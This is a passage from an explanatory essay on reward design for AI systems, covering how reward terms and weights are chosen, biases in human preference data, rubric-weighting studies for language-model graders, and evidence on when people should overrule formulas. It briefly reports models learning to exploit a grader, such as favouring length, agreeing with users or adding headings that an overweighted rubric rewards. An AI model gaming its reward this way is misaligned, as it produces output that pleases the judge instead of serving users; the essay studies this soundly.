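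Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, tested the effect of the terms more directly. They recorded simulated robots that already moved well, then fitted weights in the same way to several different lists of terms. For a two-legged robot, randomly chosen terms led to an average score of 46 on the simulation's own measure, hand-picked terms to 1,233, and terms that an algorithm selected from a large pool to 3,108. The recorded robot scored 4,242. The three lists ranked in the same order for all four kinds of robot. Other people might have picked better lists by hand, but the results show that learning the weights can't make up for poor terms.

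### Choosing the terms and asking about the weights

In Shi and Knox's method, people choose the terms before they compare imagined trips. They start by listing their objectives and asking why each one matters. Someone who wants to avoid traffic probably wants to save time, and someone who wants to avoid tolls wants to save money. They then choose a measure for each underlying objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars.

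An algorithm then removes redundant measurements by finding the cheapest list that covers everything people care about. It uses a diagram of what causes what, and treats a measurement as covered if it is on the list or if all its direct causes are covered. For example, if distance and traffic fully determine how long a trip takes, a reward that includes both doesn't need to include the trip's duration. This can replace outcomes with their causes, which is risky if the connection between them is less reliable than the diagram assumes.

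The last step is to find the weights. Suppose the reward has three terms and is measured in dollars, so the penalty for each dollar is 1. Let a be the penalty for each minute and c the penalty for each hard braking. If a is between 0 and 2 and c is between 0 and 10, every possible reward is a point in a rectangle 2 units wide and 10 units high.

A person now compares the slow trip with the fast one. The total penalty is 30a + 4 + c for the slow trip and 24a + 6 + 2c for the fast one. If the person prefers the fast trip, its penalty must be lower:

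24a + 6 + 2c < 30a + 4 + c, which simplifies to c < 6a − 2

The line c = 6a − 2 runs from the bottom edge of the rectangle, at a = 1/3, to the top right corner. The person's answer rules out everything above the line, which is 58% of the rectangle and includes the engineer's weights from the first section (a = 0.5, c = 5). If the person had preferred the slow trip, the answer would have ruled out the 42% below the line instead.

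Another question would have divided the rectangle exactly in half. If two trips cost the same, but one is five minutes faster and includes one more hard braking, the dividing line is c = 5a, which runs from corner to corner. Shi and Knox's method invents trips so that each question cuts through the middle of the remaining area. If every answer removes half, ten answers leave about a thousandth of the original area. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, so the method suits short lists of terms.

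Shi and Knox have not tested their method on people. They point out that answers can never contradict one another, because each question concerns weights that are still possible. But this also makes mistakes hard to notice, because a careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights without causing a contradiction later.

Even careful answers may mislead if people form preferences differently from how the method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied whether researchers can get people to express their preferences the way the method assumes. Checking the finished reward against the same person's preferences does not remove the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which proposes such a check, warns that it may be unreliable if the preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

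The list of terms may also be incomplete. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) think that for most real tasks nobody can list everything relevant in advance. They let people teach a robot new terms by moving its arm. For instance, someone who doesn't want the robot to spill coffee on a laptop can start with the arm directly above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels safe. The robot learns that closeness to the laptop decreases along the way. Ten positions along one movement give the robot 45 pairs to compare.

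Once a robot has learned a term of the reward function, it needs fewer demonstrations to find that term's weight. Without the term, it might interpret a single demonstration of carrying a cup around a laptop as a sign that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. In most tests, Bobu and colleagues' method, which learns the terms first, did better than a neural network that had to learn the terms and weights together. The advantage was less clear when novices taught a simulated robot.

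### Biases in preference data

Learning from people's behaviour works only if the behaviour is good evidence of what they want. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that it often isn't. They prefer to align AI systems with principles stated in advance, an approach they call prescriptive alignment. Their examples include the rule-based rewards that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, and Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides the training.

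Much of their argument comes from research on surveys. The people who provide the data may differ from the people the system is meant to serve. Some refuse to answer sensitive questions, and those who do answer may tend to agree with whatever they read or to pick the first or last option.

A reward fitted to biased choices reproduces the bias in its scores. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores the longer answer about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it.

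Researchers have found biases in the data used to train language models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues trained language models with a reward for length alone and got most of the improvement that an ordinary reward model produced. Some people may like longer answers because they contain more useful detail, so this effect may not all be bias. But a reward model can't learn to separate useful detail from length unless the two vary independently in the data.

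People's choices can also be inconsistent. Someone may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, while agreeing that nobody should have such preferences. If people make each of these choices 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the model predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. This guarantees consistency but can hide mistakes in the same way as Shi and Knox's method.

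Rodemann and colleagues also compared two methods of choosing the next word in a text, using GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The first method scored higher, by 87% to 83%, on an automatic measure of how closely the results resemble human writing. On a measure that people had designed to reward text that fits the prompt and doesn't repeat itself, the second method scored higher, by 90% to 82%. Human judges agreed with this second measure, with two-thirds finding the second method's texts more coherent and 59% finding them more fluent.

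This is good evidence that imitating human writing is not the best way to please readers. It is weaker evidence against learning from preferences, because the researchers used people's preferences to decide which measure was right. A reward model fitted to the judges' choices would probably have favoured the same texts as the written measure.

### Debating and checking a written reward

A stronger argument for writing rewards is that other people can check them. Once Knox and colleagues had the formulas, they could work out with simple arithmetic, without training a car, that seven rewards favoured a crash over staying parked.

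They recommend the same tests for learned rewards. Anyone can compare a neural network's scores for the two trips, but a correct result there is little evidence of how well the network scores other trips. They also see no obvious way to tell whether a learned reward is correct unless someone already knows the correct one. They consider it especially unacceptable to trust a learned reward blindly when safety is at stake.

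Learned rewards are easier to check if they have few terms and each term has a clear meaning. Baimukashev and colleagues learned rewards with between 10 and 20 weights and compared them with neural networks that had 609. A written reward can be just as hard to understand as a learned one if it runs to hundreds of lines of code. Transparency is therefore mainly a reason to use readable terms, and the weights can still be learned.

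Writing a reward also lets people argue about a weight before anyone uses it. The US Department of Transportation publishes a figure for how much to spend to prevent one death, which was $11.6 million in 2020. At that rate, reducing someone's risk of dying by one in a million is worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of a driving reward in money, partly because such figures already exist. Citizens can object that the department's figure is too low, which they could hardly do if the tradeoff were spread across a neural network. But economists usually estimate these figures from what people will pay for safety, so even this written weight is partly learned from behaviour.

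### Terms, weights and the standard of success

Whether a reward is learned or written, someone or something has to make separate decisions about which terms to include, how to weight them and what counts as success.

| Approach | Terms | Weights | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | Engineers choose them | Engineers adjust them | The system behaves acceptably in tests |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Engineers choose them | Fitted to human driving | Similarity to human driving |
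| Shi and Knox | People choose them with the help of an algorithm | Fitted to a person's answers | That person's preferences |
| Bobu and colleagues | People teach the missing ones | Fitted to demonstrations or corrections | What the person wants |
| Ordinary reward model | Learned in training | Learned in training | Which answers people prefer |
| Prescriptive alignment | People state principles | People state rules | Agreement with the principles |

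The dispute over weights is the narrowest. Knox and Booth documented many errors in written rewards, but they were criticizing how people choose weights and hints, and both would let people define the outcomes. Rodemann and colleagues accept that written principles can make use of data. Even a critic of learning might let a computer fit the weights, given good demonstrations and a fixed list of terms.

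People disagree more about the terms, partly because some goals are hard to put into words. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated .83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but only .54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are too few to settle much, but the result suggests a difficulty for both sides, since people's preferences may also differ on qualities they can't define.

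Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take a middle position. They treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, the system should act cautiously. Booth's experiment supports this reading, because the participants knew what they wanted but their rewards produced it only in some layouts. Rewards from 25 of the 30 participants worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when the food and water were in opposite corners.

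Booth and colleagues could count these mistakes because everyone had agreed on the goal of avoiding hunger. Driving has no such agreed measure. Many people drive faster than the speed limit, and a reward that reflects their behaviour will give speeding a good score. Adding a penalty for speeding would make the reward worse at predicting how people drive. Whether it would also make the reward better depends on whether the standard should be how people drive or what the law requires, and engineers can't decide that by recording more drivers.

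## Whether weights matter once the rubric items are chosen

Researchers can use rubrics to repeat Dawes's experiment on AI systems. They can keep the items and the grader's verdicts fixed, change only the weights, and see whether the reward still ranks answers correctly.

### From item scores to a reward

In the simplest kind of rubric reward, the grader decides for each item whether an answer meets it. If v is 1 for an item that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, the reward for K items is

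R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe a case in which equal weights favor the wrong answer. A user asks for the capital of France. One answer names Paris, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose the rubric has one item each for correctness, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the correct answer earns 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. If correctness counts three times as much as each of the other items, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it counts only twice as much, the answers tie.

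Many developers train on such rewards using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The system writes several answers to the same question and learns from how their rewards compare. A common version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only the two answers above, equal weights give the correct answer −1 and the wrong one +1, while the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give +1 and −1. Because the division removes the size of the original gap, scoring the wrong answer slightly higher does as much harm as scoring it much higher.

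Different weights can reverse the order of two answers only if each answer meets an item that the other misses. If one answer meets every item the other meets plus one more, it scores higher under any positive weights.

### Equal, official and learned weights

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compares three sets of weights on a dataset that gives the correct verdict for every item. The dataset's official weights count a "hard" item three times as much as a "soft" one. The learned weights come from a small neural network trained on separate labelled data. The researchers used two graders and five ways of processing the graders' scores, and counted how often the reward put a whole group of answers in the right order.

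Official weights did better than equal weights in four of the ten settings, worse in four and the same in two. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 1.7. Judging by the percentages, the test had about 520 groups, so each of the four losses amounts to two to five groups. Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine settings, by up to 5.2 points, and worse by one group in the other.

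The official weights should have had an advantage, because the researchers used them to define the right order. With a perfect grader, these weights would have ranked every group correctly. But a weight of three also triples the effect of a grader's mistake on a hard item, which may have cancelled the advantage.

The form of the grader's scores mattered much more than the weights. With Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, as the grader, equal weights ranked 31% of the groups correctly when the reward used only yes-or-no verdicts, and 76% when it used the model's degree of confidence in each verdict. For the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 57% and 82%. Yes-or-no verdicts leave many answers tied, and a tie between answers of different quality counted as an error.

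Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found even smaller differences in accuracy between weighting methods. In their standard method, a language model scores each item's importance from 1 to 5, and the weights are proportional to these scores. They compared it with three alternatives: grouping the items into a tree and combining scores branch by branch, giving less weight to overlapping items, and doing both. Across two graders, the alternatives ranged from 1.7 points less accurate than the standard method to 0.3 points more accurate.

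This experiment shows that one sensible set of weights could replace another with little loss, as the flat maximum predicts. It leaves open whether equal weights would have done as well, because the standard method already used importance scores.

### Equal weights without equal influence

Dawes standardized his cues so that none would dominate the sum just because of its scale. Rubric scores can have the same problem. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, the grader's score for an item is the logarithm of the odds it gives to "yes":

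score = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Suppose a grader is sure whether an answer stays under 200 words and gives it +8 or −8, but is less sure about the answer's tone and gives only +1 or −1. Meeting the length limit adds 16 to the total and getting the tone right adds 2, so length has eight times the influence of tone even though the weights are equal. The researchers define an item's reward gain as this difference between the typical scores of answers that meet the item and answers that don't. For Mistral-7B, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

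The rankings got worse when the scores were rescaled so that meeting any item added the same amount, even though the rescaling used the correct verdicts, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups in the right order fell from 75% to 70% for Mistral-7B. For Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset with 16 items per question, it fell from 37% to 22%. Giving every item equal influence should have helped, because the right order in these tests depended only on how many items each answer met.

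Rescaling fails because it also magnifies the grader's errors on tone relative to its errors on length. Suppose both scores in the example vary at random by about 1 point. Dividing the length score by 16 shrinks its random error to 0.06, but dividing the tone score by 2 leaves an error of 0.5, half as large as the effect of meeting an item. Tone now has as much influence as length, even though the grader judges it less reliably.

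Dawes's standardization corrects less, because it divides each item's scores by their total spread, including the random part. If half of the answers meet each item, the standard deviations in the example are about 8.1 for length and 1.4 for tone. After standardization, meeting the length limit would still count about 1.4 times as much as getting the tone right.

Limiting how far any single item could separate two answers worked better. It raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75% to 77% in the Mistral example and from 37% to 42% in the Qwen one.

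In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give less weight to uncertain verdicts. They ask the grader about each item in six different wordings and reduce the item's weight if the answers disagree. To decide by how much, they take about 2,000 verdicts with known answers and measure how far the grader's share of "yes" answers was from the correct answer in each, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose five of the six wordings produce a "yes" for a new item. If "yes" is correct, the grader's share is off by 1/6. If it was off by at least that much in 300 of the 2,000 known cases, the item's weight is about 0.15, compared with 1 for a unanimous verdict. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

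To isolate the effect of the weights, Pan and colleagues also tested a version with two wordings that kept the original verdicts. It beat equal weights by 0.8 to 9.1 points in all 15 combinations of three graders and five benchmarks. This challenges Dawes less than it seems to, because his formulas applied the same weights to every case, whereas these weights can differ between two answers to the same question. They also contain new information from the second wording, which helps show which verdicts are reliable.

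### Weights based on importance

Yang and colleagues tested whether giving important items more weight helps, using the same items and verdicts for every method they compared. In their own method, a language model compares two items at a time and decides which should count for more. It makes each comparison twice, with the items in opposite orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The preferred item should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, such as three times.

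For the question about France, the model would presumably prefer correctness to each of the other items and be neutral between the heading and the closing. The desired ratios form a table:

| | Correct | Heading | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The method finds weights that keep their proportions when each row of the table is multiplied by them and added up. The weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do this because the first row gives 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 and the other two each give 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so each result is three times the original weight. These weights are the table's principal eigenvector. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model can revise them once.

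On six benchmarks, accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points higher with these weights than with equal weights. The largest gain, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on a test of following precise instructions. Yang and colleagues report it as 5.79%, the gain relative to the original accuracy. They also chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may have raised accuracy a little. But accuracy hardly changed once the multiple was at least two, so it mattered which items counted for more, but not exactly how much more.

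Asking a model to write all the weights at once was much less useful, changing accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points compared with equal weights. The category labels from *Rubrics as Rewards*, such as "essential" and "optional", raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

A method that ignored importance and only gave less weight to overlapping items gained 0.9 to 2.7 points, so part of the problem with equal weights may be that they count the same thing several times. Suppose three items all measure one quality, X, and a fourth measures an unrelated quality, Y. Equal weights then give 3X + Y. If the two qualities are equally important, the duplicates do little harm, because 3X + Y still correlates .89 with X + Y. But if Y should count three times as much as X, 3X + Y correlates only .60 with the best sum, X + 3Y.

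Changing the grader had a much larger effect than changing the weights. On one benchmark of difficult questions, accuracy with equal weights ranged from 59% to 80% across five graders.

The weights made more of a difference when Yang and colleagues used the rewards for training. They trained three small models and had GPT-4.1 compare the results with reference answers, adjusting for length:

| Model | Wins before training | After training with equal weights | After training with importance weights |
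|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

Importance weights made the improvement from training two to three times as large. However, GPT-4.1 was the judge and also set the weights, so the trained models may have learned what this particular judge scores highly.

Other changes to how a reward combines its items have also had large effects on training. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, limiting the influence of single items raised Mistral-7B's score on a writing test from 43 to 52 out of 100, while training on the unlimited scores raised it only to 46. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that won 76.5% of its comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, compared with 61.9% for a model trained with equal weights. However, their full method changed some verdicts as well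 as the weights. A bad weight may do more damage in training because its errors are all in the same direction. If headings count for too much, for example, the system can learn to add them to every answer.

### When weights help to choose the items

Yao and colleagues gained 6.5 points from fitted weights partly because the language model's initial weights were poor. Those weights could put too much emphasis on secondary behaviour and too little on the main reason that attempts at a task failed. Importance was also very uneven in their rubrics, with a single stage of the work, such as finding the bug or editing the code, carrying more than half of the total weight in 89% of tasks.

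*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of weighting. It uses a bank of about 1,000 general rubric items rather than writing items for each question. To build the bank, the researchers asked a language model what distinguished the better answer from the worse in many pairs. For a new question, a small neural network picks six items from the bank. Each item's weight reflects both its relevance to the question and its general usefulness. With these weights, the method chose the better answer 82.8% of the time on RubricBench, a set of difficult comparisons. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the same six items counted equally.

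Some of the six items from a general bank may have little to do with the question, and a low weight almost removes them, so learning the weights was probably still partly a way of choosing the items. Dawes's admissions committee faced a rather different choice, because all three of its cues were relevant to every applicant.

### Weighted sums and overall verdicts

A grader can also judge an answer as a whole instead of adding up item scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* combined the two approaches by showing the grader all the items and their weights and having it give one overall score. This trained better models than either a plain rating from 1 to 10 or a fixed weighted sum. The items were evidently useful, but the grader combined them better than a formula did, whereas in most studies of human experts the formula does better.

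In other comparisons, the result depends mainly on where the items came from. Sun and colleagues used the same grader, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, for all of these results:

| Method | RubricBench | Average on three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 55.2% | 87.0% |
| Items the grader wrote itself | 59.0% | 78.5% |
| Learned items from the general bank | 82.8% | 87.2% |
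| Items written by people | 83.1% | not given |

On the general benchmarks, the grader did considerably better when it gave an overall verdict than when it used its own list of items. RubricBench is harder for overall verdicts because it uses pairs selected for their misleading superficial features. Even there, self-written items were not reliably better, averaging 57.3% across five graders, compared with 57.4% for overall verdicts.

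Qian and colleagues also found mixed results when a model wrote the rubric items from the question alone. The overall verdict beat these items on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. It scored 87.2% against 82.4% on ordinary chat, but 58.1% against 64.5% on harder chat comparisons. The researchers then improved the items by checking them for gaps and trying them on sample answers, after which the weighted sum beat the overall verdict on all six benchmarks.

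Better weights could not make up for bad items. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-checked items with ones written by a language model, accuracy with equal weights fell from 79.1% to 53.8% with one of their graders. Their full weighting method raised accuracy only to 55.1%, and guessing would give 50%.

A formula's consistency is less of an advantage over a language model than it was over human experts, because a language model can already be fairly consistent. A model's overall verdict can also take account of qualities missing from the rubric. A weighted sum will therefore do better than an overall verdict only if its items direct the grader's attention to the right things.

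Two rubrics can also be equally accurate and still reward different answers. In Sun and colleagues' study, the learned and human-written items had almost the same accuracy on RubricBench, but on 27% of the pairs one rubric was right and the other wrong. The flat maximum does not apply here, because it concerns different weights on the same items.

### What would reconcile the results

The effects of changing the weights range from almost nothing to more than 18 points:

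| Study | Comparison | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Three other schemes against importance scores | −1.7 to +0.3 |
| *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* | Official weights against equal ones | −1.0 to +1.7 |
| *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* | Learned weights against equal ones | −0.2 to +5.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Importance weights against equal ones | +1.3 to +4.2 |
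| Pan and colleagues | Certainty weights against equal ones | +0.8 to +9.1 |
| Yao and colleagues | Fitted weights against a model's own | +6.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Learned weights against equal ones, general items | +18.5 |

The numbers are not strictly comparable, since *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* counts whole groups ranked correctly and the other studies count pairs. That paper also takes the correct ranking from the rubric itself, so better weights can only compensate for the grader's mistakes. Yang and colleagues used labels that mostly record which answer people preferred, so their weights could also correct a rubric that gives credit for the wrong things.

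Even so, the pattern broadly fits Dawes's work. Weights matter little when the items are relevant and the alternative weightings are all sensible. They matter more when some items are far more important than others, several measure the same thing, or many are irrelevant.

Which answers are compared may explain some of the remaining differences. Most of Dawes's cues tended to rise and fall together, so a strong applicant was often strong on several of them. Many AI benchmarks deliberately pair answers that are close in quality, so each is more likely to meet items the other misses. New weights can reverse the ranking only in such pairs, and training may produce more of them. Once a system meets all the easy items in every answer, the differences that remain could be mostly tradeoffs, which would help explain why weights had larger effects after training than on fixed benchmarks.

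Researchers could test this explanation on a single set of items and verdicts by applying equal, random, importance-based and fitted weights to the same pairs of answers and recording how many pairs involve a tradeoff. They would then remove the overlapping items and repeat the comparison. If the explanation is right, the choice of weights should matter most where tradeoffs are common, and less once the overlapping items are removed.

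## Rare cases and missing cues

Better weights can't help if the formula leaves out the fact that decides a case. Recht retells Meehl's best-known example, an imaginary Professor Glotz who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on this record predicts that Glotz will go this Friday. But Glotz has just broken a leg, and anyone who knows this would put the chance close to zero. This is a broken-leg case, in which a rare fact outside the formula makes its prediction plainly wrong.

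A formula can also fail when a cue is recorded but too rare to weight. Suppose 1 record in 1,000 involves a broken leg. A sample of 500 records has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case no fitting procedure can estimate a weight for it. A sample of 5,000 would contain about five. Even if all five people stayed at home, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that the next one goes out would be 45%. Collecting more records eventually solves this problem, but it doesn't help with a cue that nobody records. People can take a broken leg into account without such records because they already know how it limits movement.

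Equal weights don't help much either. If a formula adds one point each for a free evening, a good film and an invitation, and subtracts one for a broken leg, Glotz still scores +2. The flat maximum applies to cues of roughly similar importance, and a broken leg should outweigh all the other cues combined.

### When overruling a formula helps

One remedy is to let an expert overrule the formula. Suppose the formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the expert reverses its answer whenever a certain warning sign is present. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one, so the policy improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases with the sign.

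Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and an expert reverses its prediction whenever a certain sign appears. If the sign appears in 30% of the cases the formula gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right, the expert corrects 60 errors and creates 80, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If the sign appears in only 5% of the cases the formula gets right, the expert still corrects 60 errors but creates only 40, so accuracy rises to 82%.

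What matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is when the formula is wrong than when it is right. It was 3 in the first example and 6 in the second. Before looking for the sign, the odds that the formula is wrong are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Seeing the sign multiplies them:

odds that the formula is wrong = (0.2 / 0.8) × likelihood ratio

If a formula is right 80% of the time, the odds favour overruling it only if the expert's evidence against it has a likelihood ratio above 4. The ratio must be above 1.5 for a formula that is right 60% of the time and above 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so experts need stronger evidence to overrule a better formula. If a broken leg cuts Glotz's chance of going out from 90% to 1%, its likelihood ratio is 891, well above the 9 required.

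The threshold also varies from case to case. A formula that is right 80% of the time overall may be right 55% of the time near its cut-off and 95% far from it. A sign with a ratio of 2 would justify overruling the formula in the borderline cases but not in the clear ones.

All these thresholds hold only if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose a formula is right 99% of the time, but each of its errors does 50 times as much harm as a needless reversal. The required ratio then drops from 99 to about 2, so even a fairly weak warning is worth acting on.

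### Judges, managers and call screeners

People often overrule formulas, and many do it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city. A points score recommended jail for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to jail.

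A judge who releases more people usually sees more of them miss court or get arrested again, so the researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used differences in leniency between judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

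The remaining 10% beat the score. They overruled it about as often as the other judges, in similar cases, and had similar experience on the bench. In a survey, they put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

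Angelova and colleagues also modelled each judge's decisions, using only the cues in the score. The better judges made better decisions than their models, and the other judges made worse ones. In terms of the lens model, the better judges gained more from cues the models left out than they lost through inconsistency. But the judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so most of these cues were already recorded, and a better formula might use them.

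Judges follow or reject recommendations partly for reasons other than accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, possibly because they changed the consequences a judge might face for a decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed jail recommendations more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. A low rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence that people are using a formula well.

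Hiring managers had similar trouble. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, where the median worker left after 99 days. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone they wanted. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. Managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

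Workers' stays were 6–7% shorter when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. The test lengthened the typical stay by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, and by about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

The researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance. Where the firms measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output, so the exceptions do not seem to have favored productive workers over ones who would stay longer.

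People did better when the formula had plainly gone wrong. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a software fault gave it some wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen.

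Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations were usually worthwhile. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The system marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. They investigated 66% of the marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they caught some of these errors but missed many.

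De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff could catch errors because they heard the calls, could look up the correct records, and had learned to do the job before the score existed. Staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The study tested whether people would notice a broken formula, so it doesn't show that they can beat a working one.

### Teams of people and AI

These three studies cover particular jobs, but many experiments have compared people, an AI system and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

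The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than using the AI alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

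A simple calculation helps explain the hotel result. A person should overrule an AI that is right 73% of the time only if they have a warning sign with a likelihood ratio above 2.7. If the person is right 55% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's, their disagreement has a ratio of only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2. People who are less accurate than the AI can still improve on it, but only if they can tell which of their disagreements are worth acting on. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

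Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect, which might have meant that the losses were disappearing. But in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported similar losses with generative AI. From 420 papers, they estimate that people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

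Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This fits Meehl's distinction between collecting information and combining it, because a person can supply a missing cue without making the final decision. However, the finding is only a correlation across studies, and the earlier review contained three experiments with a division of labour planned in advance.

*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not beat the AI alone, even on examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The study used three difficult tasks to look for a benefit in these unusual cases, where people might be expected to help most.

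### Cases that surgeons find hard

A doctor who finds a case difficult may want to set the formula aside. Nie, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine‐Learning Model*, tested whether that would help. They built a model from the records of 1,094 patients at a Beijing hospital to predict who would lose less than 25% of their weight within a year of sleeve gastrectomy, which removes much of the stomach to treat obesity. They then tested the model on 218 patients at two other hospitals.

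Ten experts saw the 41 facts about each patient that were available for building the model. They predicted the outcome and noted whether the case was hard to predict. On the measure used earlier for the medical checklists, where guessing gives 50%, the model scored 76% and the experts ranged from 41% to 59%. On the cases that at least five experts called hard, the model scored 75% (confidence interval 60% to 85%), still higher than all ten experts.

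The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the experts gave only yes-or-no answers while the model gave graded risks. When the model's risks are converted to yes-or-no answers at its chosen cut-off, its score falls to about 71%, still well above the best expert's. Its practical accuracy was modest. It was correct for 69% of the patients, while predicting enough weight loss for everyone would have been correct for 64%.

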